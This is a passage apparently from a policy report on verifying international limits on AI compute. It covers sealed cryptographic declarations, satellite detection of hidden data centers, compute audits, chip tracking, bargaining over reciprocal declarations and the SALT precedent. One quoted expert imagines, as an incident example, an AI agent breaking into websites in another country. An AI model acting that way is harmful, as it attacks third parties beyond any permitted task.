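The random number in each entry stops a rival from guessing the contents of entries the state hasn't opened. Whenever the state opens an entry, it also hands over the code of the entry next to it. Suppose the rival has a manufacturer's list of 10 million serial numbers and suspects that the chips are at a certain site. Without the random numbers, it could hash all 10 million possible entries and look for a match, which would take an ordinary computer about a minute. With a 256-bit random number in each entry, the rival would have to try 2^256 possibilities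 for every guess. The random numbers also give identical entries different codes, so the rival can't count how many are the same.

The idea comes from research on nuclear warheads. In 2005, a National Academies committee suggested that governments could exchange hashed lists of their entire stockpiles and reveal them gradually. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) developed this as a way to get reluctant states to commit to a baseline early.

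*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a sealed declaration for North Korea, which feared that a full declaration would serve as a target list if talks collapsed. The design divides the country into 151,200 squares, each a little over a mile across, and includes an entry for every square, even empty ones. North Korea would seal the whole map at the start and open one site at a time as negotiations advanced.

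This design lets inspectors check for omissions. If American analysts suspected a building, they would name its square, and North Korea would have to open that entry while the others stayed sealed. If the entry listed the site, inspectors could visit it later. If it was empty, North Korea would have to let inspectors in to show that nothing forbidden was going on. This works only for places someone already suspects, but it makes leaving a site off the map riskier, because the state can't add it afterwards.

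The invented state could likewise seal all three of its sites and open the laboratory in the first year, the cloud data center in the second and the intelligence site in the third. If the agreement broke down after a year, the rival would have learned almost nothing new. But the rival couldn't check the intelligence site until the third year, and by then the state could have finished dozens of large training runs there, a problem that missiles in a sealed bunker don't create.

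Random sampling conflicts with this kind of secrecy. A quarter of the chips are at the intelligence site, so a random choice of 59 would almost certainly include some of them, and opening those entries would reveal the address in the first round. The state could avoid this by sealing each part of an entry separately. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) sets out the technical design of the warhead-tracking system that Pomper and colleagues proposed, in which each field of a record has its own random value. For chips, the state could open the serial number, keep the location sealed and bring the chip to a neutral site, as Shavit suggests. Inspectors would then know that the state still had the chip, but not whether it had been at the location in the sealed entry, so a chip in use at an undeclared site would pass the check.

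Under Perry and Zhukov's system, whenever a warhead moved or went for repair, its owner would send a new sealed record containing the code of the previous one, so that nobody could later rewrite the history. A mathematical proof attached to each record would show that the change followed the treaty's rules without revealing the change itself. The system combines an American hash function with a Russian one, so that neither government has to trust the other's function. A similar proof could show that the invented state's sealed entries add up to 60,000 H100-equivalents and that no serial number appears twice.

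Sealing only proves that a list hasn't changed, and a government can seal a false one. Perry and Zhukov think a false list is unlikely for warheads, because the United States and Russia already track them in internal databases, and keeping a second, fake set of records would risk losing track of a nuclear weapon. The argument is weaker for chips, because losing track of a few hundred H100s would be much less dangerous.

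A state could make a sealed declaration without a treaty. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes how a country might promise on its own to limit its deployed missiles, publish a sealed list of its silos, and open the ones selected by a public random-number generator. Anyone with satellite images could check that the chosen silos were empty. Satellite images can't show whether a server rack is empty, so a state that tried this with AI chips would still have to let someone inspect the site.

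## Whether undeclared government compute could be found

A declaration, whether sealed or open, covers only the sites a government chose to list, and skeptics consider this flaw fatal. Suppose a state has three military data centers and trains a forbidden model at one of them. It will declare the other two accurately and welcome inspectors to both. Its rivals can discover the third only through satellites, spies and other intelligence, which they had before the agreement. They hardly need the declaration if their intelligence can find the site, and the declaration may falsely reassure them if it can't.

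Skeptics also think declarations put honest states at a disadvantage, because they reveal the location of every secret site while cheats reveal only those they can spare. The record of other agreements partly supports them. Syria left chemical weapons out of its declaration for more than a decade, and Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies instead of finding them itself.

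How far this argument goes depends on what outsiders can learn about a secret data center without its owner's help.

### Classified computers in the public record

The United States keeps secret what its intelligence computers do, but it does not always hide the buildings that house them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has a well-known data center at Bluffdale, Utah. Press reports during its construction put its power supply at about 65 megawatts, which would run some 46,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. However, reporters described the center mainly as a place to store and search data, and the agency has not published a list of its machines.

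In other cases, a rival could learn from a public contract that the compute exists, but not where it is. In 2021 Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a ten-year, $2 billion deal to supply the NSA with high-performance computing, partly for AI. The company said the equipment would go into a data center run by QTS, a commercial operator, but did not say which one or how many chips the deal covered.

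Secret work is also spread over several cloud companies. AWS opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and a second in 2021, and Microsoft opened its own Top Secret cloud in 2021. In 2020 the CIA chose five companies (AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM) to compete for the intelligence agencies' cloud work. The companies advertise these services but not the locations of the servers. The nuclear-weapons laboratories are more open. El Capitan's speed is public because its owners submitted it to the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

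China used to submit its machines too, but it went from holding more than 220 of the 500 places in late 2019 to fewer than 70 by the end of 2024. By 2021 it reportedly had two computers faster than one exaFLOPS, before the United States had any, and it submitted neither. American sanctions on Chinese supercomputing centers are the usual explanation. Outsiders still learned a lot about one of the two, a new machine in the Sunway series, because scientists published research they had done on it. One of their papers won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. A computer that only the Chinese military used would produce no such papers.

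### Why public inventories miss them

The Top500 ranks supercomputers twice a year using Linpack benchmark results that owners choose to run and submit, so it is not a complete count, though people sometimes mistake it for one. An intelligence agency can stay off the list by not submitting a result. Companies can do the same, which is why many of the largest commercial AI clusters are also missing.

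Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, looks for large AI data centers without relying on owners to declare them. It searches public sources and earlier research, then confirms the details with building permits, company documents and satellite images. It also estimates who owns the world's AI chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use these data to ask how much hardware could escape an agreement.

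| Frontier AI chips | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some small and some unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Housed in facilities that Epoch identified | About 3 million | 15% |

The last row overlaps with the others. The 85 percent of chips it covers are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch searched only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources. A more thorough search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of the untraced chips too, which would leave around a million with no known owner. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

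That limit seems unreliable for government compute. A chip in one of Amazon's Top Secret regions counts as traced because Amazon owns it, although nobody outside knows where it is or which agency uses it. A government that worked through cloud companies could therefore hide chips from its rivals without adding to the million untraced chips. However, a single cluster of a million H100s would be extraordinarily hard to hide, because it would need about 1,000 megawatts.

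### What satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The larger sites can be identified by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s can be only about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that are normally found on much bigger buildings. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those over 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Smaller clusters need only cooling equipment that is common in any neighborhood.

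| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centers of at least this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts come from a 2023 study that lacked data on many Chinese and company-owned sites, so they are probably too low. They also leave out factories, cryptocurrency mines and other buildings that use a lot of power around the clock. So even when analysts find a building that uses more than 10 megawatts, they still have to work out whether it contains AI chips.

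The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from a computer program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the method's true limit could be well under 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

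Their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, they can't rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents going undetected, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that their estimates for hidden sites are very uncertain. This uncertainty matters for military compute because a military has more reason than most owners to hide a site.

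Whether a detection limit of 10,000 chips is good enough depends on the agreement's cap. At the speeds the MIRI draft assumes, a cluster that size would take 28 hours to reach the draft's cap of 10^24 operations. It would take nearly 12 days to reach 10^25, the cap in the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and more than three years to reach 10^27, the cap that Koopmanschap and Barten list for Aguirre's proposal. Satellites could therefore help a lot in policing the loosest cap but hardly at all with the strictest.

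The limit will also get worse over time, because satellites detect signs of power use and chips keep doing more computation with the same power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts this improvement at about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, after three years a 10-megawatt site could hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents and perform 10^26 operations in about four weeks, down from 117 days.

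Improvements in distributed training would make undeclared compute even harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be smaller than the data centers satellites can reliably find. If splitting the work added 30 percent to the cost, a government could easily afford it.

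Most other search methods need the suspected state's permission. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Electricity records can show a large constant load only if the utility hands them over. Sensors that detect vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave sovereignty and legal obstacles out of their analysis, but warn that these may prevent detection before technical limits do. At a foreign military base they almost certainly would, leaving an outside government with only satellites and its own intelligence services.

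### How many chips might stay hidden

Some forecasters are much more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both countries can inspect. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most of these are in enormous data centers, and the governments would find the rest through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and the chipmaker TSMC. In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox similarly put about 99 percent of AI compute in large data centers that governments could declare.

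These figures are compatible with Epoch's 15 percent. Epoch worked from public sources, while the *Plan A* estimate assumes two powerful governments that want to find the chips and can make companies disclose their records. But a government hiding its own project would have every reason to withhold the relevant records. The 98.5 percent estimates the share of chips that cooperative governments could find, and is little evidence of the odds of catching a government that cheats. The suggestions for further work on *Plan A* describe its modeling of covert projects as a "current best guess".

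The remaining 1.5 percent would also be a lot of hardware, about 303,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. That many H100s could perform 10^26 operations in under four days.

An agreement that slows AI down can tolerate a hidden project of that size, but a ban would be defeated by it, because the project's importance depends on what everyone else is doing. In the Plan A scenario, open projects continue for years with far more compute. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has roughly 200 million, and the project falls behind. Under the MIRI draft, all the open projects would have stopped, so the same covert project could be the most advanced in the world.

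### Accounting for the sites a state declares

A government could do forbidden work in a declared building instead of a secret one. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. At declared sites, verifiers confirm that the reported work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, and that the machines did no other large-scale work. They also look for undeclared clusters. A government that cheats will choose the check that is easiest to beat, so if the first three each catch 95 percent of violations and the search for undeclared clusters catches 30 percent, the system is only about 30 percent effective.

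The third check, called compute accounting, resembles a financial audit. The verifiers estimate how much computing a site did in a month, perhaps from sensors that measure each chip's power draw. The operator hands over records of its jobs, and the verifiers rerun random pieces of those jobs to see whether the results match. If the recorded jobs don't add up to the estimated total, the chips did something else. Jobs that ran unusually slowly or used more power than expected would also suggest hidden work.

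The precision this requires depends heavily on the cap. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s running at half speed perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. Four percent of that is just over 10^24, so under the MIRI draft a 4 percent measurement error could conceal a banned training run. Under a cap of 10^26, the site couldn't exceed the cap in a month even if all its chips were used. Baker and colleagues expect measurements from outside the chip to leave a considerable margin of error, and warn that an honest operator whose programs run inefficiently might fail the audit.

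Some verification proposals try to protect secrets by rerunning the jobs on a small "trusted cluster" that both sides have secured and that would release little more than a pass or a fail. This might satisfy a company, but a defense ministry would have to load classified code and data onto a machine that its main rival had helped to secure, and a single hidden flaw could expose them. The technology also isn't ready. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. They conclude that states couldn't verify rules on data-center computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

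*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argues that checks have to withstand deliberate cheating, especially if military systems get no exemption and successful cheating could bring a strategic advantage. A method that is adequate for commercial AI may therefore fail at a military site.

### Machines that supposedly do other work

It can be hard to prove that a powerful computer is not training AI. For example, the United States could declare the supercomputer El Capitan and say that it is used only for nuclear-weapons physics. Baker and colleagues offer several ways to check such a claim, but most of them are poorly suited to this machine.

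The operator could move the work to chips that aren't specialized for AI, but the laboratory bought El Capitan's processors for their speed. The laboratory could do the same work with neural networks, which verifiers would know how to audit, but weapons scientists would be unlikely to want to replace all their physics programs just to make inspection easier. It could also show the work to the verifiers, though Baker and colleagues suggest this only for work that isn't sensitive. Finally, someone could design a special audit for weapons simulations, but it would have to work without exposing them.

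The remaining option is to classify the work from the code, the layout of the machine, or the way data moves through it. Governments would not reveal the code, but they might agree to reveal patterns of data movement. Simulations and AI training tend to move data between processors differently, and weapons simulations rely much more on 64-bit arithmetic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes classification from outside measurements, such as power use, as difficult when a government is trying to deceive, and more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code.

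Plausibility checks don't help much either, because a weapons laboratory can plausibly claim that its computers are simulating weapons. By contrast, Baker and colleagues point out that an AI company would look suspicious if it claimed to use $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

An intelligence agency that only runs finished models would be easier to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests slowing the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the building. The agency could still use them to answer analysts' questions, because sending text requires little data transfer, but the chips couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the cabling but not to the questions. This wouldn't suit El Capitan, whose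 simulations also need fast connections throughout the machine.

### Supply records, insiders and spies

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips first and buildings second, partly because of military secrecy. If an agreement covered every data center above 5 megawatts, inspectors would ask to enter buildings that run classified networks, even though many of these buildings contain no AI chips. In 2024, data centers used more than 80 percent of their power for work other than AI. If the agreement relied on a register of chips instead, inspectors would not ask to enter buildings that have no AI chips.

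Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips fairly well. TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips, three companies make the high-speed memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If tracking worked from the day an agreement began, a state could hide only chips it already had, so verifiers would need to search for hidden stocks just once.

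A hidden stock of chips would become more dangerous even if it couldn't grow. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then 50,000 hidden chips could do after two years what would take 450,000 today. The chips would wear out, but probably too slowly to offset this gain.

Supply records are weaker evidence about governments than about companies. They may show that a cloud company bought 100,000 chips without showing how many it reserved for an intelligence agency. The records a government's rivals most want to see are also the ones it has the most power over. China would have to rely on American companies' accounts of what they sold to the Pentagon, and the United States on Chinese companies' accounts of what they sold to the Chinese military. Outside monitors at chip factories would reduce this problem for records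 of production, but not for records of who finally receives the chips.

Insiders could report undeclared compute that other methods miss. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, without counting most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. Baker and colleagues want agreements to set up formal channels for whistleblowers, with rewards and asylum. They suggest that employees regularly visit an office run by the verifiers, so that nobody can tell who reported something.

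The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 287 people know, the chance of at least one report is about 25 percent in the first year and 76 percent over five years. If 30 people know, it is about 3 percent and 14 percent. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and a military can lower the real one by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. Baker and colleagues consider this ability the main weakness of relying on people. They add that AI may replace many of the engineers, although someone will still have to build the data centers.

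The NSA also seems very unlikely to send its staff for regular private talks with Chinese officials, and the Chinese military seems just as unlikely to send its staff to American officials. Talks with an international body might be a little more acceptable. The people most likely to reveal a secret program are probably outside it, such as builders, electricians and employees of chip suppliers, who may notice an unusual order without being sworn to secrecy.

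The Soviet biological weapons program is a discouraging precedent. It expanded greatly in the early 1970s and came to employ tens of thousands of people, but Western governments did not learn its true scale until about 15 years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. He revealed more than years of outside observation had.

Intelligence agencies have been better at finding large construction projects. In September 2009, the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. They had been watching the site for years, and the plant was not yet operating. A data center also takes time to build, so an agency might find one before it did any harm. But a big enough cluster could complete a forbidden training run within days of being switched on, while enriching uranium for a bomb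 takes months or longer.

According to Harack and colleagues, a state's own intelligence can reveal a rival's activity in broad terms, such as its investments in chips and power, but can't reliably show what the computers are doing. So without a duty to declare, finding a military data center would prove nothing by itself, which is a weakness in the skeptics' position.

Declarations can also make intelligence work easier. Suppose satellite analysts find 40 buildings near a rival's bases that look like data centers above 10 megawatts, and 34 of them are on the register. They can then concentrate spies, intercepts and further pictures on the other six. Some of those six may run payroll systems and contain no AI chips, which the rival could show by letting someone in. The skeptics' case is much stronger below 10 megawatts, where analysts may have thousands of ordinary-looking buildings to consider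 and crossing off a few dozen declared sites would hardly help.

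## Unequal holdings and bargaining over reciprocal declarations

If the United States and China exchanged lists of their data centers, each would have fewer buildings left to search, but they would give up different amounts of secrecy. The United States has several times as much AI compute as China, and the two governments probably own different shares of the chips in their countries. Each would favor the kind of declaration that requires it to give up the least secrecy.

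### National shares

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles public data on about 500 AI supercomputers. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75 percent of their combined performance and China about 15 percent. The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so adding a single entry can noticeably change these shares.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates, using customs records, that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorts chips by owner instead. It estimates that five American companies owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with Google at about 25 percent, while Chinese companies owned just over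 5 percent.

The American lead seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's data, reports that the United States accounted for 60 to 63 percent of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

China's holdings are much harder to estimate, partly because analysts disagree about what belongs in the total.

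| Estimate of China's AI compute | H100-equivalents | Smuggled chips | Chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips by owner | About 1 million | Left out | Left out |
| Epoch AI, with its median smuggling estimate | About 2 million | Included | Left out |
| ChinaTalk | About 2.8 million | Included | Included |

The smuggling estimate alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's compute in two ways, by adding up its possible supplies and by working out how much its AI models need. The two results were close, but ChinaTalk is confident only to within an order of magnitude.

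The unit of measurement also changes the size of the gap. According to Banyan Hill, China received 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 percent of the computing power. In data from Pilz and colleagues, American systems had about 4.8 times the 16-bit performance of Chinese ones. When Pilz and colleagues rated each chip at the lowest precision it supports and compared it with an H100's 8-bit speed, the totals were 850,000 H100-equivalents for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. A chip that can't do 8-bit arithmetic counts for half as much under this second method. Negotiators could therefore argue over a technical definition that makes one country look much weaker.

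### Government and private shares

Companies owned about 80 percent of the capacity that Pilz and colleagues recorded in 2025, up from less than 40 percent in 2019. The public share fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent, and the rest had mixed ownership. Epoch AI found that the computing power of public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, and that of private clusters by a factor of 2.7. If both rates had continued, the public share would have fallen to about 9 percent by September 2026.

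These figures are weak evidence of how much compute armed forces hold. The public category includes universities, and Pilz and colleagues sort systems by owner, so the chips that Amazon reserves for American intelligence agencies count as private. They think their data cover government systems better than company ones, because governments tend to be more open. Better coverage would inflate the public share, but the data omit classified clusters, which has the opposite effect. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of either country's compute its military controls.

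The gap is especially wide for China. Epoch AI's category for Chinese owners covers companies based in China, and its *AI Chip Owners* points out that this doesn't mean the Chinese government owns the chips. But the state controls some large Chinese data-center operators, such as China Mobile and China Telecom. China could classify their chips as commercial while the United States classified them as government compute, and China's declared government share might be several times higher under the American classification.

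### How the counting rule changes the bargain

In a hypothetical case, State A has 10 million AI chips, and its government owns 2 percent of them. State B has 1.5 million, and its government owns 20 percent. A's government also reserves another 500,000 chips in companies' data centers, and B's reserves another 50,000.

| Chips that both states declare | State A | State B | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
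| All chips | 10,000,000 | 1,500,000 | A, by 6.7 to 1 |
| Privately owned chips | 9,800,000 | 1,200,000 | A, by 8.2 to 1 |
| Government-owned chips | 200,000 | 300,000 | B, by 1.5 to 1 |
| Government-owned and reserved chips | 700,000 | 350,000 | A, by 2 to 1 |

A declaration that covers only government chips would rank B ahead of A. A newspaper in A could truthfully report that B's government has 50 percent more AI chips than A's, though A's companies have more than six times as many chips as all of B.

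The rule matters even more if the parties later base limits on these figures. An equal ceiling of 250,000 government-owned chips would make B give up 50,000 and let A add 50,000, while A's companies could keep buying without limit. An equal ceiling of 5 million on all chips would make A give up half its chips and let B more than triple its holdings.

B could also lower its declared figure without losing any computing power. If its government sold 200,000 chips to a friendly company and rented them back by the hour, a declaration of government-owned chips would fall from 300,000 to 100,000. Including reserved chips wouldn't help, because hourly rentals are not reserved. A national total that includes privately owned chips would prevent this, which is probably the best argument for declaring one, with the state's share on a separate line.

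### Enough to verify, but too much to reveal

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals so often keep arming when both would save money by agreeing to stop. To rely on an agreement, a state has to see enough of its rival's arms to judge whether the rival is complying. But if it sees too much, it learns where the rival is vulnerable and could use this in a war. An agreement therefore needs enough disclosure to show compliance, but not so much that it endangers the disclosing state. Coe and Vaynman trace this problem in Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

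Suppose country A would trust country B only if it had a list of B's government data centers, but B's generals think they can safely reveal only their total compute. The two governments can't reach an agreement on these terms, even if both sincerely want one. They could reduce what A needs to know, for example by setting a higher training cap that lets A ignore small clusters. Or they could make disclosure less dangerous, perhaps by letting B spread its chips over more sites before it lists them.

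Declaring the locations of compute sites is more dangerous for a state whose chips are concentrated. Suppose B keeps its 300,000 government chips at three sites, while A spreads its 200,000 over 40. If both declared their sites, A could plan to destroy all of B's government compute with a handful of missiles, while B would have to hit 40 places to do the same. Even then, A would have millions of private chips to fall back on. So a weaker state can have good reasons to refuse a rule that a stronger one finds easy to accept.

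Vaynman and Volpe, who compared missile silos with biological weapons, set out a more general theory in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They consider how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the civilian economy. Agreements are hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is deeply integrated, because inspectors then need close access, which exposes unrelated secrets.

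AI chips do badly on the first test because an H100 in a ministry is identical to one in a bank. How they do on the second depends on the installation. The French military's Asgard machine sits apart in a fort, so inspectors who counted its chips would learn little about French companies. Inspecting a cluster that a defense ministry shares with a commercial cloud would reveal information about both. The theory also implies that a count of all chips is easier to check than a count of military ones, since inspectors wouldn't have to decide what each chip is for. But they would have to enter many more company buildings, and they would still have to tell uses apart if the agreement limited what the chips may do.

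Daley, who applies both theories to AI, thinks these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. The rival's domestic critics cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Daley wants any monitoring system to let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, but acknowledges that this may not work against a determined government.

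### What each side gains and loses

The most obvious gain for a leading state is a better figure for its rival's compute. ChinaTalk complains that American policy on chip exports rests on "hunches" about how much compute China has, and calls for cloud companies to identify their customers. A Chinese national total would help with the same problem. The United States would give up fairly little by declaring its own total in return, because outsiders already have decent estimates for the big American companies, but disclosing the government's classified clusters would be a larger concession.

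The leader may also lose the chance to surprise. Daley argues that a state has little reason to warn its rival if it expects its lead to become permanent and decisive. The challenger would welcome that warning. Even if the leader does not expect such a lead, the two states would share an interest in warnings only if the drawbacks of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy.

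A declaration can be awkward for the challenger, B, whether the figure is low or high. Suppose outside estimates of B's chips range from 1 to 3 million. If B has only 1.1 million, secrecy makes it look stronger than it is, and the true figure might encourage A to take a harder line. If B has 2.9 million, the true figure might alarm A into tightening its export controls. B gains most from openness when exaggerated fears are leading A to do something B dislikes, such as starting its own crash program.

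Declaring even a national total could also expose China's smuggled chips. Suppose China declared 1.9 million H100-equivalents, while its known legal purchases and domestic production came to 1.2 million. American officials would attribute much of the 700,000 difference to smuggling and could use the figure to argue for tighter controls. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025.

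Investigators already draw conclusions from mismatches in trade records. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs offices also classify goods differently. A Chinese declaration would be stronger evidence because it would come from Beijing. But private companies probably hold many of the smuggled chips, and the government would first have to persuade them to admit having them.

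The United States could get around this with an amnesty, promising not to use a declaration as evidence against the owners of chips that were in China before a set date. Congress might object that this rewarded smugglers. But without such a promise, Beijing would have a strong reason to omit those chips, which would make its declaration false from the start.

Smaller powers have less to reveal and fewer ways to find out about others. A country without spy satellites would learn much more from American and Chinese declarations than it could on its own, provided the two governments didn't keep them confidential between themselves. But it might have only one important military cluster, and declaring it would reveal its location and foreign supplier. Pilz and colleagues note that France, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have begun investing in domestic AI infrastructure, and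 that Washington could cut off their chip supply if the projects threatened its dominance. Such a government might not want to tell Washington exactly how fast it was expanding.

Some smaller countries host chips that larger ones use. Current American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in foreign data centers, with some restrictions. Epoch excludes this capacity from its smuggling estimate. An exchange of declarations between only the United States and China would also omit it, unless each side had to declare the compute it rents abroad. Daley expects any workable system to need the cooperation of countries that host chips and cloud services.

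### The SALT figures

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969 without agreed figures on the weapons they meant to limit. The Soviet delegation wouldn't say how many missiles its country had, so both sides used American figures for Soviet forces, which came largely from satellites. The journalist John Newhouse reports in *Cold Dawn* (1973) that a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, took an American delegate aside and asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues, who apparently weren't supposed to know the details.

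The United States and the Soviet Union still reached an interim agreement in 1972, which stopped the construction of new land-based missile launchers without stating how many each side had. The United States counted 1,618 Soviet launchers, including some under construction, and had 1,054 of its own. It could count the silos by satellite, so the agreement didn't require the Soviet Union to disclose its total or the United States to trust a Soviet figure.

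The choice of what to count drew criticism in Washington. The Soviet Union had about 2,358 missile launchers to America's 1,710, including those on submarines. The United States had roughly twice as many warheads and more long-range bombers, but the agreement limited neither. Critics pointed to the launchers, and in 1972 Congress approved an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. An American senator could make the same complaint about the invented figures for A and B, 200,000 chips against 300,000.

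During the SALT II talks, Soviet negotiators finally supplied their own figures. Their chief, Vladimir Semenov, reportedly remarked that they had just repealed 400 years of Russian history. When the two leaders signed the treaty in June 1979, the Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and bombers and the United States 2,283. The declarations gave totals for each type of weapon but no locations. The treaty never took effect, but START later built on the practice of exchanging data.

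Negotiators could try the 1972 method with compute. Washington could offer its estimate of China's chips for Beijing to accept, and Beijing could do the same for American companies using published figures. China would then avoid the embarrassment of declaring smuggled chips. But if the American estimate were 1 million and China had 2 million, Beijing would accept the estimate and leave the other 1 million out of the deal. Intelligence agencies may have better figures than the public ones, though probably none as reliable as a count of missile silos from photographs. The method looks close to useless for classified clusters because neither side has a dependable estimate of the other's.

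### What governments and companies said in 2026

In New York on September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, so nobody was offering chips in return for information.

Five days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China about AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese government calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House promised the next exchange by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super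 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and Beijing said it would take place in November.

Bessent gave more detail on November 10, before traveling to a summit in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

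None of this requires either government to declare its own chips or its companies'. The incident channel might occasionally reveal something about state compute, if a military system caused the incident and its owner chose to report it, but experts who spoke to VOA expected a narrower use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gave the likely example of an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. He said both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most that the two countries can achieve given their relationship.

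In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. These evaluators could check what a company trains and might notice a large government contract, but they would have no right to enter a military data center.

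### Possible trades

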